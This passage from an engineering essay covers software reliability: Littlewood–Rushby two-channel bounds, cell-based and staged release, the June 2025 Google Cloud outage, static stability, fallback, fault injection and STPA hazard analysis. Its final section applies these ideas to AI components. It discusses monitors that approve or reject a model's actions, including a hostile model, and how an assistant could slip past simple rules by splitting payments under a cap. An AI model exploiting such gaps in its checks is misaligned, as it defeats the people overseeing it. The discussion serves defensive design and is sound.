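The calculation also assumes that p_A and p_B are known, but in practice assessors only have opinions about them. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues accept that these opinions will not be independent. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the developers understood the plant, in which case p_A is 0.0005 and p_B is 0.005. If the developers misunderstood it, both probabilities are 11 times as high. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻², but the average of the product is 3.25 × 10⁻⁵,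 more than three times the 10⁻⁵ obtained by multiplying the averages.

Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term, C, for the probability of a mistake that defeats both channels, such as a wrong statement of when the reactor is in danger. The bound becomes roughly C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, in line with British nuclear guidance on common causes, which brings the total to 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improved both channels to 10⁻⁴, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. C limits the calculation much as βq limits the beta-factor model, and it covers the failures that are hardest to foresee.

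The value of p_B is difficult to justify. Testers can support a p_A of 10⁻³ or even 10⁻⁴ by running many realistic demands. The evidence for p_B is mostly indirect, such as a mathematical proof that the design meets its specification and reasons to believe the specification is right. Littlewood and Rushby think values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible, but they concede there is "no experience" in assessing them. By the 3/n rule, supporting 10⁻² from a track record would take about 300 comparable channels that were all perfect, and nobody can observe perfection directly.

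Failure-free operation is evidence only against faults frequent enough to have appeared during that period. Suppose an assessor gives B a 50% chance of being perfect and assumes that an imperfect B would fail once in 1,000 demands. After 3,000 demands without a failure, the probability that B is perfect rises to about 95%. If an imperfect B would fail only once in a million demands, the same record leaves the probability at about 50%, although a fault that rare would also do much less harm.

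A second channel can also shut the system down when nothing is wrong. At a power station, this mainly costs money, but an aircraft that stops using a healthy computer may lose something it needs. Littlewood and Rushby therefore also require confidence that B will not act without cause, and they recommend that it check properties of the whole system. On the A340, this could mean checking the amount of fuel in each tank. Checking that each computer met its own specification could easily have missed the problem, because mistakes in the specifications were part of the cause.

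### Cells and staged release

Other designs limit how many people are affected by the failures that get through. In a cell-based service, the operator divides the system into complete, separate copies and assigns each customer to one. With 20 equal cells, a failure that stays in one affects 5% of customers. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* recommends this design to limit the damage from bad software updates and "poison pill" requests, which make whatever processes them fail. The flight plan that stopped both UK systems was such a request. With separate cells for different groups of flights, it would still have disabled the software that read it, but the other cells could have continued to process most plans.

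This works only if the failure stays in its cell. If the service automatically retries a failed request in the next cell, a poison pill request can disable every cell in turn. The cells also share the component that directs customers to them, so AWS keeps that component simple.

Staged release applies the same idea to changes. The operator installs an update in a small part of the system, watches it, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* suggests starting with a canary cell, a small cell used to test the change before most customers receive it. Suppose an update reaches 1% of machines on the first day, 10% on the second, 50% on the third and all of them on the fourth. A fault that appears within hours affects 1% of machines, while one that takes two and a half days to appear affects half. A wrong setting that matters only when a memory unit breaks,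 like the one in Tokyo, gets through every stage.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google already used staged release when an outage disrupted its cloud services worldwide on 12 June 2025. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduced Google's incident report in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. A separate copy runs in each region, but every copy reads policy data that Google replicates worldwide almost instantly.

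On 29 May, Google added code for a new kind of quota check to Service Control and released it one region at a time. No region showed a problem because the new code ran only when a certain type of policy existed, and none did yet. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone added such a policy with some fields left blank by mistake, and it reached every region within seconds. The new code had no way to handle a blank field, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

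Engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The developers had included a switch to turn off the new check, and within 40 minutes the check was off in every region. Small regions recovered first. In the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's status page was down too, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

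Google said it would have caught the fault in staging, its test environment, if the new check had been behind a feature flag, a setting that activates new code gradually. That is plausible, but it assumes somebody would have tried a policy with blank fields during the trial. Releasing the policy data one region at a time would have limited the damage even without such a test. The blank fields would have crashed Service Control in the first region, and since engineers noticed the real crashes within two minutes, even a short pause before continuing would have protected the others. Google has promised both measures. It also plans to make Service Control fail open, letting requests through when a check breaks.

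Two outages later that year at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar cause. According to InfoQ (2026), a configuration change disrupted its network for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025, and another affected roughly 28% of the applications behind it for 25 minutes on 5 December. Cloudflare released software in stages but sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds. The company said it rarely needed that speed, and in *Code Orange* (2026) it announced that it had finished work to make such changes safer. An operator under active attack may still have to send out a defence everywhere immediately, giving up the protection of a staged release when a mistake is most likely.

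### Running so that nothing new has to happen

A system is statically stable if it can lose a part and carry on without starting anything new. AWS runs many of its services in three zones, with each zone at about two-thirds of the load it can handle. If one zone fails, the other two can carry everything. Running less equipment and starting more after a failure is cheaper, but it depends on the machinery that starts new equipment, which may have failed too. In the AWS outage of October 2025, for instance, customers who needed new virtual machines could not get them.

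AWS separates the control plane, which makes changes such as starting a machine, from the data plane, which does the everyday work. Each physical server keeps a local copy of the information it needs to direct network traffic, so its virtual machines keep communicating if the control plane stops. The outage at Google gives some support for this separation. BTW Media's *One policy every region* reports that existing infrastructure at Google largely kept running while customers could no longer inspect or change it.

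Spare capacity does not help if the system does not detect that a zone is failing. Suppose one of three zones has a gray failure, and a request passes through four services, each of which picks a zone at random. The request has a (2/3)⁴ chance of avoiding the bad zone, or about 20%. If it stays in the zone where it started, the chance is about 67%. AWS therefore keeps traffic for its basic services within one zone. It also installs updates in different zones on different days.

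Static stability requires 50% more hardware than the load needs with three zones and 25% more with five. The system also keeps using old information, which is harmless for a list of addresses that rarely changes, but not for the access rights of an employee dismissed an hour ago.

### Amazon's case against fallback

Static stability removes the need for many fallbacks, and Amazon advises engineers to avoid them. In AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, the engineer Jacob Gabrielson illustrates the advice with an outage from about 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show delivery times for each product. The database that held them could not handle every request, so each web server had a cache. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every server queried the database, and it locked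 up. This took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which needed the same database. Without the fallback, the cache failure would only have kept customers from seeing delivery times.

Gabrielson argues that a fallback must be worse than the normal method in some way, or it would be the normal method. A fallback also runs rarely, so mistakes in it stay hidden until an emergency, when it adds load to a system already in trouble. He prefers to put the effort into making the normal method more reliable. If a fallback is essential, he recommends running both methods all the time and using the results of both, which turns the fallback into failover.

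One objection is that a service has to do something when a part it depends on stops. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* tells engineers to continue with old data, default values or a page with one section missing. It also recommends a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests to a failing service but occasionally lets one through to check whether the service has recovered. These are fallbacks in the ordinary sense, and so is Google's plan to let requests through when the quota check breaks. The AWS page nevertheless repeats that engineers should generally avoid fallback.

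The two pieces of advice are compatible if what matters is how much work the fallback requires from the rest of the system. Leaving out the delivery times would have reduced the load on Amazon's database, while querying it directly multiplied the load. The graceful-degradation guidance is consistent with this, since it recommends fallback paths much simpler than the normal one. Gabrielson's advice is also specific to online services. An aircraft designer cannot rely on the caller trying again later, or test an ejection seat by keeping it in continuous use.

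### Fault injection and drills

Engineers can also inject faults into a service while customers are using it. Netflix began doing this around 2010 with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen servers during working hours. Netflix engineers later rehearsed losing an entire AWS region. When a real fault hit AWS's Virginia region in September 2015, Netflix moved its traffic elsewhere. It reported only a brief disturbance and credited the rehearsals with limiting it.

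In a drill, the tester chooses which fault to inject but does not need to know what it will reveal. Switching off a server can expose a missing spare, a wrong password or an alarm that goes to someone who has left the company. Drills can find weaknesses in the response that nobody had listed, but only for faults that somebody thought to inject. Gabrielson points out that simulating a failed cache on one server would not have exposed the weakness at Amazon, because the database could easily handle one server's requests.

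The evidence that drills prevent outages is thin. Netflix's account comes from the company itself, and there was no similar company without drills to compare it with. Injected software faults may also be unlike real ones. In 2013 Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues reported more than 3.8 million injection experiments on three real systems. The ordinary tests consistently caught up to 72% of the injected faults, so those faults poorly represent the ones that survive into service. A system that copes with them may not cope with faults that are harder to detect.

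### Hazard analysis by control structure

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the two researchers behind the 1986 software experiment, developed a different way of searching for hazards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begins with the losses to prevent, such as a death. The analyst then draws who or what controls each part of the system, including software, staff and managers, and asks of every command how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities. Applied to the Cruise car's command to pull over after a collision, they might give:

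| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The car stays in fast traffic |
| Given when it causes a hazard | Someone is under the car |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car moves before a remote employee has looked |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car drives on although something is holding it back |

Finally, the analyst looks for ways each unsafe command could come about. To write the second row, the analyst considers when pulling over would be dangerous, even if every part of the car is working. This can be done without predicting a classification error or a blocked lidar, although the row is easy to write in hindsight, after the crash.

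Leveson and John Thomas cite a comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute in the United States, in which experts applied several methods to a real nuclear plant design. Only STPA found the scenario behind an earlier incident at the plant that the analysts did not know about. This is a good kind of test because the answer was fixed in advance, but it concerned one incident and the account comes from STPA's developers.

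Independent comparisons are less one-sided. In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students analyse three systems with fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis, and STPA. The students found more software safety requirements with STPA but took longer. In 2019 Sulaman, Beer and colleagues compared STPA with failure modes and effects analysis on a car's collision avoidance system. Both methods found nearly all the types of hazard. STPA found more software errors, and the older method found more component failures. The 2015 study used students rather than experienced analysts, and both studies counted hazards on paper without showing which would have led to accidents. The results support using both methods, but they do not show that either one finds every hazard.

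### Which methods carry over to AI components

Methods that limit damage transfer best to AI systems, because they do not depend on what is inside the component. A company can release a new model to 1% of users first, give each AI agent its own small budget and passwords, and keep the previous model running so it can switch back. A gradual release still misses faults that take time to appear, and an attacker can wait until everyone has the new model. Running copies of a model in different cities protects against local fires and floods, but the copies give the same wrong answers.

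Functional diversity also carries over where the task is physical. A lidar can find an obstacle that a camera-based network misses, and a spring-loaded brake or a motor too weak to hurt anyone works whatever the network does. Engineers using STPA can treat the model as another controller and identify when its commands would be unsafe, without explaining why it would give them. This is manageable for a car that can steer, brake and accelerate, but an AI agent that can write and run any program has no such short list of commands. Fault injection carries over partly. Engineers can feed a model a broken sensor signal or a false search result, but a model that copes with one wording may fail on another.

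Littlewood and Rushby's bound is particularly attractive when A is a learned component, because p_A is then less trustworthy than p_B. Tests of a neural network may be a poor guide to its failure rate in new conditions. But even if A starts to fail on every demand, the bound rises only to p_B (1% in the example) plus the allowance for shared mistakes, as long as the claim that B is perfect also covers the new conditions. The Simplex architecture depends on a similar separation between an untrusted controller and a trusted check.

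Wan and colleagues prove a related result for a monitor that repeatedly approves or rejects a model's proposals. If the model cannot bypass the monitor, the probability of a violation is at most the sum of the monitor's error probabilities at each decision, plus the probability that the fallback's own guarantee fails. This holds even if someone replaces the model with a hostile one halfway through. But the sum grows with every decision. A monitor that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so to keep the sum below one in 1,000 over that hour, its error probability at each decision must be less than about 3 in 100 million.

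A perfect monitor needs an exact statement of what must never happen. For a robot arm, this might be a speed limit and a boundary. Zheng and colleagues report serious problems of scale and specification when engineers apply formal verification directly to large foundation models. They recommend verifying only the parts whose correctness engineers can specify. The model would output its conclusions in an explicit form, such as a list of objects with positions and uncertainties, and would need to be able to report "unknown". Ordinary software could then check the plan against that list, but the proof would not cover a pedestrian the model had left off it.

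Open-ended work is harder still. An engineer could write and verify a short program that blocks any payment above £1,000 by an AI assistant. The assistant could still make twenty payments of £900, so the engineer adds a daily limit. Neither limit would stop it from emailing a confidential file. Each new rule requires someone to foresee another kind of harm. A general rule against harmful messages would cover them all, but a program has to understand language to apply it, so the second channel becomes another language model. Nobody can plausibly claim that such a channel is perfect, and the two models may fail on the same messages, so the simple multiplication no longer holds. The engineer can instead narrow the task until a simple check covers it, for example by letting the assistant prepare payments but not send them. The assistant then does less of the work it was bought to do.
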